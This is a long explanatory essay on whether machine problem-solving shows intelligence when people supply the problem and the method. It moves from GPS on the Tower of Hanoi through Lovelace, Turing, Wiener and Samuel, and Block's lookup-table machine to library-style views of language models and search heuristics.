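# Is machine problem-solving intelligent when people supplied the problem and the method?

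## What people supply and what the machine does

Since the 1950s, computers have solved problems that people find hard, such as proving theorems, planning routes and beating strong players at chess. In nearly every case, a person chose the problem, put it into a form the machine could work on, and wrote or trained the program that solved it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about where the intelligence lies. Some attribute it to the machine, because the machine found the solution. Others attribute it to the designer, meaning anyone who wrote, trained or set up the machine. Still others hold that the solving involves no intelligence at all.

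A *problem specification* gives a solver the starting situation, the permitted moves and the test for success. A *method* is the procedure the solver uses to reach a solution. People can supply the specification without the method, and programs differ greatly in how much of the method their designers wrote.

### A puzzle with 27 positions

In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, disks of three different sizes start stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993), the psychologist John Anderson describes the puzzle as a "toy" task that played an important part in the early study of problem-solving, and he still found it useful for explaining the basic ideas.

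The three-disk Tower of Hanoi has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 legal positions, because each disk can be on any of three pegs and the size rule fixes the order of disks that share a peg. The textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* lists the seven moves of the shortest solution. The largest disk cannot move until the two smaller disks are together on the spare peg, and they must then move back on top of it. The least number of moves for n disks is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

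One of the programs that solved this puzzle was the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began to develop in 1957. Another textbook chapter, *GPS*, describes their ambition as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. A good deal hangs on "suitable". Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists five things that GPS needs before it can begin:

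| What GPS needs | In the three-disk puzzle |
|---|---|
| A test for the solution | All three disks are on the third peg |
| Terms for describing any position | Names for the disks and pegs, and a way to record which disk is where |
| Moves, with the conditions for making them | Shift a disk from one peg to another, if neither peg holds a smaller disk |
| Kinds of difference between positions, with tests for them | Disk 3 is on the wrong peg; disk 2 is; disk 1 is |
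| A table linking each difference to the moves that reduce it | If disk 3 is on the wrong peg, move disk 3; and so on |

Whoever set up a new task for GPS also had to rank the differences by importance. For this puzzle, the useful ranking puts the largest disk first, because the rules restrict its movement the most.

The table contains two kinds of help. Its first three rows specify the problem, and anyone who buys the puzzle gets the same information on the box. The last two rows and the ranking amount to a hint to deal with the big disk first and to fix a disk that is in the wrong place by moving that disk. So the designers had supplied some of the method before the program ran, on top of the general method they had written into GPS. Finding the right form for a problem was also serious work. Ernst and Newell (1967) devoted a whole conference paper to it, *Some issues of representation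 in a general problem solver*.

### The first moves

The general method in GPS is *means-ends analysis*. The program finds the difference between the present position and the goal, then chooses a move that reduces it. If the conditions for that move do not hold, the program makes meeting them a subgoal and applies the same analysis to it.

The pegs are A, B and C, and the disks are numbered 1 to 3 from smallest to largest. All three disks start on A and must end up on C. The most important difference is the position of disk 3, and the table links that difference to moving disk 3. GPS therefore checks whether disk 3 can move from A to C. It cannot, because disks 1 and 2 are on top of it. GPS sets a subgoal of getting those two disks onto B, since they would also block disk 3 if they were on C. Disk 2 ranks higher, so GPS checks whether it can move from A to B. Disk 1 is in the way, and the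 next subgoal is to get disk 1 off A without putting it on B, which leaves only C. Nothing prevents this, so after three rounds of comparison GPS makes its first move, disk 1 to C.

The program now returns to the goals it had put aside. It moves disk 2 to B. Disk 3 still cannot go to C because disk 1 is there, so the program moves disk 1 from C to B and then disk 3 to C. After four moves, it has removed the largest difference. The same analysis applied to disk 2 produces the last three moves: disk 1 to A, disk 2 to C, disk 1 to C. The program has found the shortest solution, and nobody wrote that sequence into it.

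The third move shows why the subgoals matter, because it takes disk 1 *off* the peg where it has to end up. A solver that strictly followed a cruder rule, which Anderson calls hill climbing, would not make this move, since it would choose only moves that make the position look more like the goal. According to Anderson, people are also reluctant to make such moves, but they set subgoals much as GPS does. He reports that a volunteer in a 1977 experiment, thinking aloud over a four-disk version, reasoned that disk 4 had to go to the third peg, but disk 3 was in the way, so disk 3 had to go to the second peg, but disk 1 was in the way there, so disk 1 had to move. In another experiment, Anderson and a colleague found that people took longer over a move when they had to set more subgoals before making it.

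Newell and Simon intended this likeness, because they were building a theory of human thought as well as a machine. Their *Human Problem Solving* compares explaining thought to explaining a conjuring trick. A good theory predicts the performance and also identifies the processes that produce it. They included means-ends analysis in the program partly because they believed that people use it.

### Well-structured problems

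Unlike most problems, the Tower of Hanoi is tidy. Simon collected six characteristics of what people in his field called a *well-structured* problem. First, there is a definite test for a solution that a machine can apply. Second, the start, the goal and every position in between can be represented in a *problem space*, the set of positions that a solver can reach or consider. Third, the legal moves can be represented in a problem space too, along with any illegal ones the solver might want to consider. Fourth, so can everything the solver could learn about the problem. Fifth, if the solver acts on the outside world, its representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computation.

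The puzzle meets these requirements easily. The one about the outside world doesn't apply, because GPS never moves a physical disk. Simon was interested in how few other problems meet them. Even proving theorems in formal logic may not, because a person may find a proof by reasoning *about* the logical system from outside it, or by analogy with an earlier proof, and neither resource need be in the original problem space. Chess falls short for other reasons. A best move exists in principle, but in most positions no machine can calculate far enough to find it, so a chess program maximizes a rough score instead and may still lose the game. Over a whole game, the opponent's replies also keep changing the problem.

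Designing a house fails almost every requirement. There is no definite test for a good house, and no list of all the materials and shapes that an architect might think of halfway through. Some properties of the building appear only after the builders have gone. (Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Simon supposes was not part of the design.)

Simon drew two conclusions that are in tension. He thought the line between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague enough that machines would need no new kind of process to cross it. He also thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized for a solver. The inventor of the three-disk puzzle did most of the formalizing, and the user of GPS did the rest. Simon conceded that much of the effort in problem-solving goes into formalizing the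 problem, but he rejected the charge that all the real problem-solving happens there.

### From a stored answer to a learning rule

People who want a machine to solve the Tower of Hanoi could supply any of four things, and each leaves a different amount for the machine to do. GPS is somewhere in the middle of this range.

People could supply the answer itself. A program that stores the seven moves as a list and prints them solves the puzzle only by reproducing a solution it was given, much as a musical box plays a tune.

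People could supply a step-by-step procedure. For three disks, each odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk one place along the cycle A to C to B and back to A, and each even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk alone. The procedure stops after seven moves. A clerk who didn't know the goal could follow it and finish with the stack on C. No step involves comparing a position with the goal, because whoever devised the procedure had already worked out that this was unnecessary.

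In a heuristic search, people supply some guidance but don't specify the sequence of steps. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that steers a search towards promising options without guaranteeing success. The GPS example uses "largest disk first". With three disks, this guidance is hardly necessary, since a computer can check all 27 positions almost instantly. With twenty disks, there are 3²⁰ positions, about 3.5 billion, so some guidance becomes useful.

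People could instead supply only a learning rule and a score. Suppose a program starts with random legal moves. It gains a point whenever the stack reaches C and loses a little for each move, and after every attempt it strengthens its preference for the moves that led to high scores. This is a simple case of *reinforcement learning*. With enough attempts, the program can settle on the same seven moves, although nobody told it anything about large disks or subgoals. Its designer still chose which moves were permitted and what earned a point.

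Real programs are hard to classify by what people supplied. Hormann (1964), in *Designing an Artificial Student*, describes Gaku, a system that learned to solve increasingly difficult versions of the Tower of Hanoi. Hormann had given Gaku more than a learning rule and a score. It also had mechanisms for planning, induction (drawing general rules from cases), writing programs and handling the particular problem, with an executive program to coordinate them, so a good part of the method was there before Gaku started learning. A later paper, *Abstracting the tower of hanoi*, describes a program that generated its own abstractions, simplified versions of the puzzle that it could use to organize a search of the full one. When the program searched the whole space, these abstractions cut the search exponentially. They do much the same job as the hint that a user had to write into GPS by hand. People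 still supplied the procedure for making the abstractions, but this was less direct help than supplying the abstractions themselves.

### What the question is about

All four kinds of program can print the same seven moves. Someone reading the printout might ask whether the performance was intelligent, who deserves the credit for it, or whether the machine was conscious while it worked. These are separate questions, but people arguing about machines often switch from one to another.

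In ordinary life, credit often goes to someone other than the one who did the work. A racehorse's owner collects the prize and the trainer gets the praise, though the horse ran the race. A pupil who solves an equation by a method she learned last week may be using her intelligence even if most of the credit belongs to her teacher. So even if a machine's designer deserves the credit, it takes a further argument to show that the machine is not intelligent.

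Consciousness may also be separable from intelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes intelligence from sentience, the capacity to feel. It notes that the idea of thought without feeling is an old one, which Christian orthodoxy may have applied to God and the angels. Some philosophers hold that a machine without feelings could not have thoughts *about* anything. In their view, whether a machine is intelligent is connected to whether it is conscious, but they have to defend that view.

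People use the word "intelligence" in two ways, which further complicates the question. In one use, it is an ability measured by results. Newell and Simon use the word this way in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends in the face of variations and difficulties, and they say that we can recognize intelligent action "by its effects", whether or not a human performs it. On this account, it does not matter who stated the ends. In the other use, intelligence is a quality of the process that produces the results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans this way when it says that thinking well involves apt conception, true representation and correct reasoning. On this view, a right answer reached in some other way would not count as intelligent.

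Judging by results can distinguish between these methods, because the test includes variations on the problem. From an unusual starting position, the stored list of seven moves is useless and the step-by-step procedure also fails, though the procedure could handle five disks if it ran for longer. GPS can start from any position, and with a new description it can work on a different puzzle. But judging by results and judging by process can still lead to different conclusions. A table with 27 rows, giving the best next move for each legal position, never fails on three disks. Someone who judges by results has no reason to rank it below GPS on this task, and can only ask for a wider task. Someone who judges by process will say that the table contains no thinking, however wide the task becomes. Newell and Simon looked at both results and process. They insisted that a program is not a black box,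 and that a researcher can open it up and relate its structure to its behaviour.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, used computer problem-solving as evidence that intelligent aliens would think as people do. It gives his claim some support if methods such as means-ends analysis arise because hard problems require them, whoever is solving them. But if GPS uses means-ends analysis only because Newell and Simon took it from people and wrote it in, then the program's resemblance to human thought is evidence about the people who wrote it, and hardly any evidence about alien minds.

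## The view that the intelligence is the designer's

The designers of GPS wrote part of its method and left the program to find the moves. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote about a machine that would get its whole method from people, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Babbage designed the Engine as a mechanical general-purpose computer but never finished building it. Its users would have controlled it with punched cards that specified each operation and the numbers to use in it. Lovelace discussed the Engine in notes she added to her translation of an article about it by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea.

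In the last of these, Note G, she warned readers against exaggerating the Engine's powers. She thought people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing, then underrate it once they discover their mistake. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a piece of mathematical analysis but not anticipate any mathematical truth.

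The example in the same note makes clear how much work the ordering took. The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions that turn up in many formulas, and Lovelace explained how the Engine could compute them one after another. She used an equation that ties each number to the earlier ones:

0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

The A's depend only on n. For example, A₀ is −½ × (2n − 1)/(2n + 1), and A₁ is n. With n = 1, the equation becomes 0 = −1/6 + B₁, so B₁ is 1/6. With n = 2, it becomes 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃, so B₃ is −1/30, and the series continues indefinitely. A person had to derive the equation, break it into single arithmetic operations, and decide where the Engine should store each intermediate result. The Engine then only had to carry out those operations, much like the clerk who follows a step-by-step procedure for the Tower of Hanoi.

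But the person giving the orders need not know the answer. Lovelace made this point in Note F, where she said that nobody has to have worked a formula out beforehand, provided they know the operations to go through. She hoped the Engine would settle some questions in astronomy. Of about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the moon's motion, the published calculations agreed exactly on only 101, and for fourteen of them they disagreed about whether the number was positive or negative. She even imagined people inventing laws for series at random and letting the Engine produce results that they might not otherwise have thought of obtaining. (She expected this to be little more than a philosophical amusement.)

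Later readers have found three claims in Lovelace's remark: that a machine originates nothing, that it can never surprise us, and that the credit for whatever it does is ours. Only the first is clearly hers. She comes close to contradicting the claim about surprise, since a machine that settles a dispute among astronomers has given them an answer they didn't have. Her remark describes what the Engine could do, which doesn't settle who should get the credit for it.

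### Turing's answers

The mathematician Alan Turing answered all three claims in a 1948 report and a 1950 paper. In the paper, he proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that a machine that did well at this would have a good claim to be thinking. He also discussed the objections he expected, including Lovelace's.

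On originality, Turing mostly agreed with Lovelace. He quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had pointed out that her remark about one machine did not rule out a later machine that could learn or "think for itself". Turing didn't blame her for not expecting such a machine, since the evidence available in 1843 gave her no reason to. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate things, then the Engine could have done so too. That is a large assumption, and the argument doesn't support it. The argument shows only that the limitation Lovelace described, if there is one, lies in the programs people knew how to write, not in the Engine's design.

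Turing also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by a teacher, or the effect of following well-known general principles. This is a fair challenge to a strict standard of originality, because if work stops being original once we can trace it to earlier influences, very little human work is original. A critic can reply that a person adds something to what she was taught and a machine doesn't, but the critic then has to explain what the person adds without just repeating that she originated it.

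Turing also noticed that people were misquoting Lovelace. In the popular version, a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, but he pointed out in a footnote that her sentence does not contain the word "only". Adding it turns her claim that the Engine will carry out any procedure we can spell out into a prediction about every machine that anyone will ever build.

Turing answered the objection that machines never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had rushed his own calculations and got them wrong. He expected the critic to say that the surprise was his own creative act and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

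Surprise is weak evidence of intelligence, since weather and dice also surprise people. Turing mentioned a small program of his on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to work out from the replies what it would say to an untried number. He was probably right that nobody could, but nobody would call the program clever either. He made a stronger point when he argued that people, especially philosophers and mathematicians, wrongly assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it has all the consequences of that fact. If that were true, working out consequences would be worth nothing, and there would be no reason to admire a mathematician for proving a theorem from axioms that everybody already accepted.

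In his 1948 report, Turing observed that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind and training, because someone who has found out the rules of its behaviour is much less tempted to call it intelligent. A designer knows most or all of the rules, so we should expect designers to be unimpressed by their own machines whether or not the machines are intelligent. Their reaction is therefore poor evidence either way.

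In the 1948 report, Turing also answered the objection that any intelligence in a machine is only a reflection of its creator's, the last of five objections he listed. He compared this view to giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, but he would not claim the results as his own unless he had communicated them to the pupil. He might have foreseen roughly what the pupil would do, but not the details.

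The comparison's condition about communicating the results is useful because it separates a designer who supplies an answer from one who supplies a way of finding answers. The person who typed in the seven moves for the Tower of Hanoi had communicated the result, but Newell and Simon had not. The comparison can't show that the machine is intelligent, because a pupil already has a mind and the objector doubts that the machine has one. Turing's reply defeats the inference from "we made it" to "the intelligence is ours", but it leaves open the possibility that the designer's intelligence went into the design and none went into the solving.

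By 1950, Turing had a plan for building a machine that would be more like the pupil. He thought a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate could fill the store in about fifty years if they threw nothing away. To speed this up, he proposed writing a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then educating it. Rewards and punishments could be part of the teaching, but a teacher who used nothing else could convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments he gave. The child machine would therefore also need to take instructions in some language. Turing predicted that its teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside it. He said this made it strange to insist that the machine can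 only do what we know how to order it to do.

### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years later, two people who knew the new machines well disagreed about this in the journal *Science*. One was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He held that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations.

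Wiener's main example was a checkers program that learned from past games. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of its games to adjust the weight of each factor in a position, so that the weights fitted the games it had won. People had chosen the factors, and Wiener admitted that the list might be rigid. Even so, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had written it. Wiener thought it showed originality in its tactics and even in the weights it settled on.

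The checkers program he had in mind came from IBM, and Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it, disagreed. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply Samuel published that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, unless it malfunctions. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. A few years later, Burck (1964) gave business readers the same opinion in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, writing that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it".

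Samuel's point was about where his program's play came from, and he presumably did not mean that it could play no better than he did. He was right about the source, since the program's final weights all followed from its rules and the games it had studied. But "put in" can mean two things. A coin that comes out of a money box is the same coin that somebody put in. A theorem follows from its axioms, but someone still has to find the proof, which has sometimes taken centuries. The weights were in the checkers program only in the way that a theorem is in its axioms. If getting from axioms to theorems takes intelligence when a person does it, then a machine may also have used intelligence to reach a conclusion that follows from what was put in.

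Samuel also argued that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that man's will is an illusion and our actions are as mechanical as the machine's. This shifts the dispute from intelligence to free will. Samuel also concedes quite a lot here, because his argument implies that if human actions turned out to be mechanical, the case against the machine would apply to people too.

The two men also worried about different things. Wiener was mostly concerned with control. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine, but it could finish its task long before they did, when criticism would be useless. This could happen without the machine having a will, or any intention that didn't come from its programmer. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible can bankrupt its owner by doing just what he asked. Samuel was not persuaded. He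 later commented on another of Wiener's papers, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, calling it level-headed and contrasting it with later papers such as the 1960 article.

### A machine that only looks things up

In both the Turing and the Wiener examples, the machine does some work that its designer didn't do. The view that the intelligence is the designer's is much more convincing when the designer has done all the work. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence, at least in conversation, is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than someone else.

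Suppose the test lasts an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is huge but finite. A large, clever, well-funded team goes through all of them and keeps those in which every second sentence, the machine's share, is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write them as one particular person would, and Block suggested his Aunt Bertha. The team then records all of these conversations on tape.

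The machine needs little besides these recorded conversations. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. If the judge asks about the sea, Aunt Bertha might complain that it once ruined her best shoes. If the judge then asks what colour the shoes were, says he doesn't believe her, or brings up Napoleon, the programmers have already written that conversation too.

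This machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge says, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. It works like the 27-row table for the Tower of Hanoi, but on a vastly larger scale. Turing had considered a tiny version, a recording of someone reading a sonnet with a switch to turn it on at the right time. He trusted that a few questions about the poem would expose it. The programmers of Block's machine have recorded the answers to such questions too.

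The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine, and Block gave a rough calculation to support it. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block assumed that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, a figure he admitted was utterly arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

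Block didn't think this mattered. The people he was arguing against had offered an account of what intelligence *is*, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute an account of that kind, even if it breaks the laws of physics. (He did suggest some economies. The team could store the conversations as a branching tree, so that no opening appears twice, and could restrict the test to Basic English, with its vocabulary of 850 words. He also pointed out that most people would get bored and do rather badly in a long test, so the machine needn't be perfect.)

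Newell and Simon could have answered Block from their view that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Perhaps intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett put a version of this answer to Block, who replied that it supported his own point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. Block also thought the proposal faced a dilemma. A trimmed version of his own machine might qualify if it only had to postpone the explosion for long enough. But if a machine had to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also work only because our tasks are short.

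Block's argument succeeds against a definition of intelligence, but it does much less to weaken the ordinary practice of judging by results. The universe has no room for anything like 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recordings, so a machine that replies sensibly to whatever people say for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block could fairly ignore this limit when discussing what "intelligence" means, but it is good evidence about how an actual machine works.

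### When the performance is an echo

Block had a second example for readers who suspected him of simply giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays two grandmasters at once. He has the black pieces against one and the white pieces against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second. When the second grandmaster replies, Jones plays that reply against the first, and so on. Each grandmaster thinks that he is facing Jones, and in fact they are playing each other. Jones is certain to score exactly one point out of two, from either a win and a loss or two draws, which would be a remarkable result for most players. He got the method from a comic book. (Block had heard from a colleague that the story was true.)

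Anyone who learns how Jones got his moves stops treating them as evidence that he is good at chess, without redefining any words. Block's general principle is that a performance is misleading *to the degree* that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. Jones differs from the string-searching machine in when the thinking happens. The grandmasters think about each position during the game, as a person at the other end of a two-way radio hears each question. The machine's programmers never hear the judge, because they did all their thinking in advance. Block concluded that the machine itself has the capacity to reply, which Jones and the radio lack, but he denied that this capacity amounted to intelligence.

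Block thought the machine was unintelligent because all it does is search a list, although the word "echo" might suggest that his reason was its history. In a footnote, he supposed that a cosmic accident had produced exactly the same machine, with the same recordings on its tapes. There would be no programmers to credit with Aunt Bertha's remarks, but Block said the machine would be just as unintelligent as before, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. For him, the programmers' role explains only why the original machine seems intelligent. They wrote the list, so the intelligence that seems to be the machine's is theirs.

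This is why Block's argument does not extend to every machine that people design. He considered the objection that we could then say of any intelligent machine that its intelligence is its programmers', and he rejected any such principle. If people ever make an intelligent machine, he expected, they will do it by giving it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence will then be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. When the string-searching machine makes a pun, some programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation, and his colleagues can congratulate him. If a machine learned to make puns, there may be nobody to congratulate. Similarly, Turing's teacher can claim the results he communicated but not the others.

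Block said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He thought richness might have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and wished he could say more. He didn't require the processing to resemble ours, since he allowed for intelligent Martians whose minds work quite differently. But he gave no way to tell how much richness is enough. GPS passes the test about puns, because nobody had given it the seven moves. Block's two cases don't show whether GPS's single general method makes its processing rich enough for it to have a little intelligence of its own.

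### Libraries and librarians

This view is harder to state for a language model, because it isn't obvious who the designer is. Engineers write the training procedure but not the sentences the model learns from, and most of them couldn't answer many of the questions it answers. The modern version of the view therefore gives most of the credit to the enormous number of people who wrote the text.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues put this version forward in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They think the debate about whether large models are intelligent agents rests on a misconception. They instead class the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into a single number, and a shopper can act on it without knowing any of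 those people. On this view, someone who asks a model how to treat a burn is consulting other people in a new way, and even if the answer is excellent, calling the model clever would be as odd as calling the price of wheat clever.

The comparison fits much of what people do with these systems. It also explains why a fluent answer is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person who had read almost nothing. But something can pass on other people's knowledge and still be intelligent, as teachers do. Turing noted in 1948 that a person who grows up in isolation develops no intellectual power. People spend about twenty years absorbing the techniques of others, and then a few of them make a few discoveries and pass them on. If learning nearly everything from the culture ruled out intelligence, people would not be intelligent either. Showing that a model is not an *agent*, with aims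 of its own, would not settle the question, because something might be good at finding solutions without wanting anything. Models also no longer learn only from text. When developers further train a model with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, they reward whatever works, including steps that no writer ever wrote down.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald gave the name "bibliotechnism" to the library view, which holds that a language model passes on information as a photocopier or a printing press does and cannot create new content. Models plainly produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argued that this does not immediately refute the view, because new text that a system assembles from human writing may still inherit its meaning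 from that writing, though less directly than a photocopy does from its original.

They found new names harder to explain. Suppose a model working on a program creates a file, makes up a name for it and keeps using the name correctly. No earlier writer used that name for that file, so it is hard to see whose meaning the model could be passing on. The explanation would be easy if the model had beliefs and intentions, as a librarian does, and meant the name to stand for the file. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it does explains its behaviour well. An interpretationist could accept the easy explanation without looking for anything further inside the model.

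A defender of the library view could reply that hospital software can give every newborn a record number that nobody has used before, and the number refers to the baby, but we don't suppose that the software means anything by it. The number refers to the baby because people set up the practice of numbering patients. Perhaps the programmer who asked for the file plays the same part as those people. This reply seems less convincing when the model chose to create the file and nobody told it to name anything, but it does show that a new name alone doesn't prove there is a new mind. Even a model with beliefs would not necessarily be intelligent. On the interpretationist account, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, and Lederman and Mahowald said explicitly that they were making no claims about intelligence.

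A language model is far too small to be Block's string-searching machine. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), at two bytes each, fits into two terabytes, while the machine's list of conversations would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Nor did anyone at the company think of the pun and include it. In these respects, a language model looks more like the machine that Block said would have its own intelligence, because its designers supplied a general procedure for learning and training produced the rest.

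But Block also described an intermediate case, a hybrid with a fairly small stock of recorded conversations and a bag of tricks, which he thought might do as well in a Turing test as most people would. He modelled the tricks on a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning them into questions. A sceptic can say that a language model is this hybrid on an enormous scale, except that training found the tricks. The two terabytes show that the model does not store whole conversations, but they don't refute the sceptic, because the model may have learned either general ways of solving problems or a very large number of narrow ones.

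So a language model falls between Block's cases, and where it falls can vary from answer to answer. Models can repeat passages from their training text nearly word for word. A model that recites a well-known proof is doing roughly what Jones did, and its performance is evidence about the mathematician who found the proof. When a model solves a problem whose solution was neither in the text nor known to the people who trained it, it has no grandmaster to copy. Those people deserve credit for building the model, but they can't have supplied the solution.

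## The view that solving hard problems is intelligence, whoever set them up

Someone can specify a problem completely without being able to solve it. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they settle exactly what counts as winning, but a person who has memorised the page may still play badly. Newell and Simon built their account of intelligence on this gap. On their account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. They thought this disposed of a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without already knowing what it is. A searcher only has to recognise the thing when it turns up. (Plato's own answer was that we remember it from a previous existence.)

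There are usually far too many candidate solutions to check them all. Suppose a task takes ten steps and offers ten options at each step. That makes ten billion (10¹⁰) possible sequences, which a computer checking a million a second can get through in just under three hours. With twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and the same computer needs about three million years.

Suppose a heuristic discards eight of the ten options at every step. Ten steps leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and twenty steps leave about a million, which the computer can check in a second. But the heuristic may sometimes discard the right option. If only one sequence works, and the heuristic keeps the right option 95% of the time, the solution survives ten steps about 60% of the time and twenty steps about 36% of the time. The number of sequences also keeps growing. At forty steps about a trillion are left, which would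 take the computer nearly two weeks to check. Newell and Simon accepted that selectivity usually only postpones the explosion. They said that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices" about what to do next.

It follows that a solver doesn't show more intelligence by searching more. Newell and Simon noted that chess programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million branches or more before moving, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. They wrongly thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining around 200 million positions a second. Their account of intelligence is compatible with this result only if a player can win a match despite choosing what to examine less wisely than the loser.

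Newell and Simon also saw that a problem must have some pattern for intelligence to be of use in solving it. If the solutions lie at random among the candidates, one solver can outdo another only by luck. Their simplest example of a useful pattern was the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could try one number after another for X. A better program detects the unwanted CX on the right and subtracts it from both sides, then removes the B on the left in the same way, and finally divides. Newell and Simon credited this second procedure with considerable intelligence, and they thought it was clear where its guidance came from. The programmer had built in the rule that both sides must undergo the same operation, but the program had to find the unwanted terms itself because they depend on which equation it receives.

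### Searches whose authors did not know the answer

Minsky conceded in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, completed in 1960, that a computer can in a sense do only what someone tells it to do. But people can tell it to search even when they have no idea how to solve the problem. If they can check a proposed answer, and an answer exists, a program that tries everything will eventually find it, so Minsky called every well-defined problem trivial in that sense.

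He didn't think much of trying every possibility, though. Searching all the paths through a game of chess would involve some 10¹²⁰ choices of move, and a computer made from every particle in the galaxy would still take impossibly long. Most of his paper is about ways to narrow a search, by recognising kinds of problem, learning from earlier attempts, and planning. So a programmer need not know the answer, but somebody or something has to supply a way to narrow the search, and people who credit the designer with the intelligence will want to know who or what supplied it.

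An early case was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of the first 52. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that it also found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, which exceeded its inventors' expectations. The same page rates the program as equal to a talented mathematician. That is generous, because it failed on fourteen theorems and all 52 belong to an elementary part of logic in which anyone can check whether a formula is valid with a truth table. However, the program had to derive each formula from the book's axioms, and a truth table doesn't show how to do that. Although it is only one proof, the new proof is the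 most telling result, because neither the people who set the problem nor the people who wrote the program had supplied it.

The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby asked in 1952 whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He argued that it could, if it selected among random variations. The designer gives the machine a source of randomness and a test. The machine varies its play at random, keeps the variations that do better and discards the rest, as natural selection does with organisms. For example, a program that scores positions with ten numerical weights might change a few of them at random, play the new version against the old one, and keep whichever wins. The designer needs to know the rules to tell which version won, but he doesn't need to know why its weights are better, so his own skill at chess doesn't limit the machine's.

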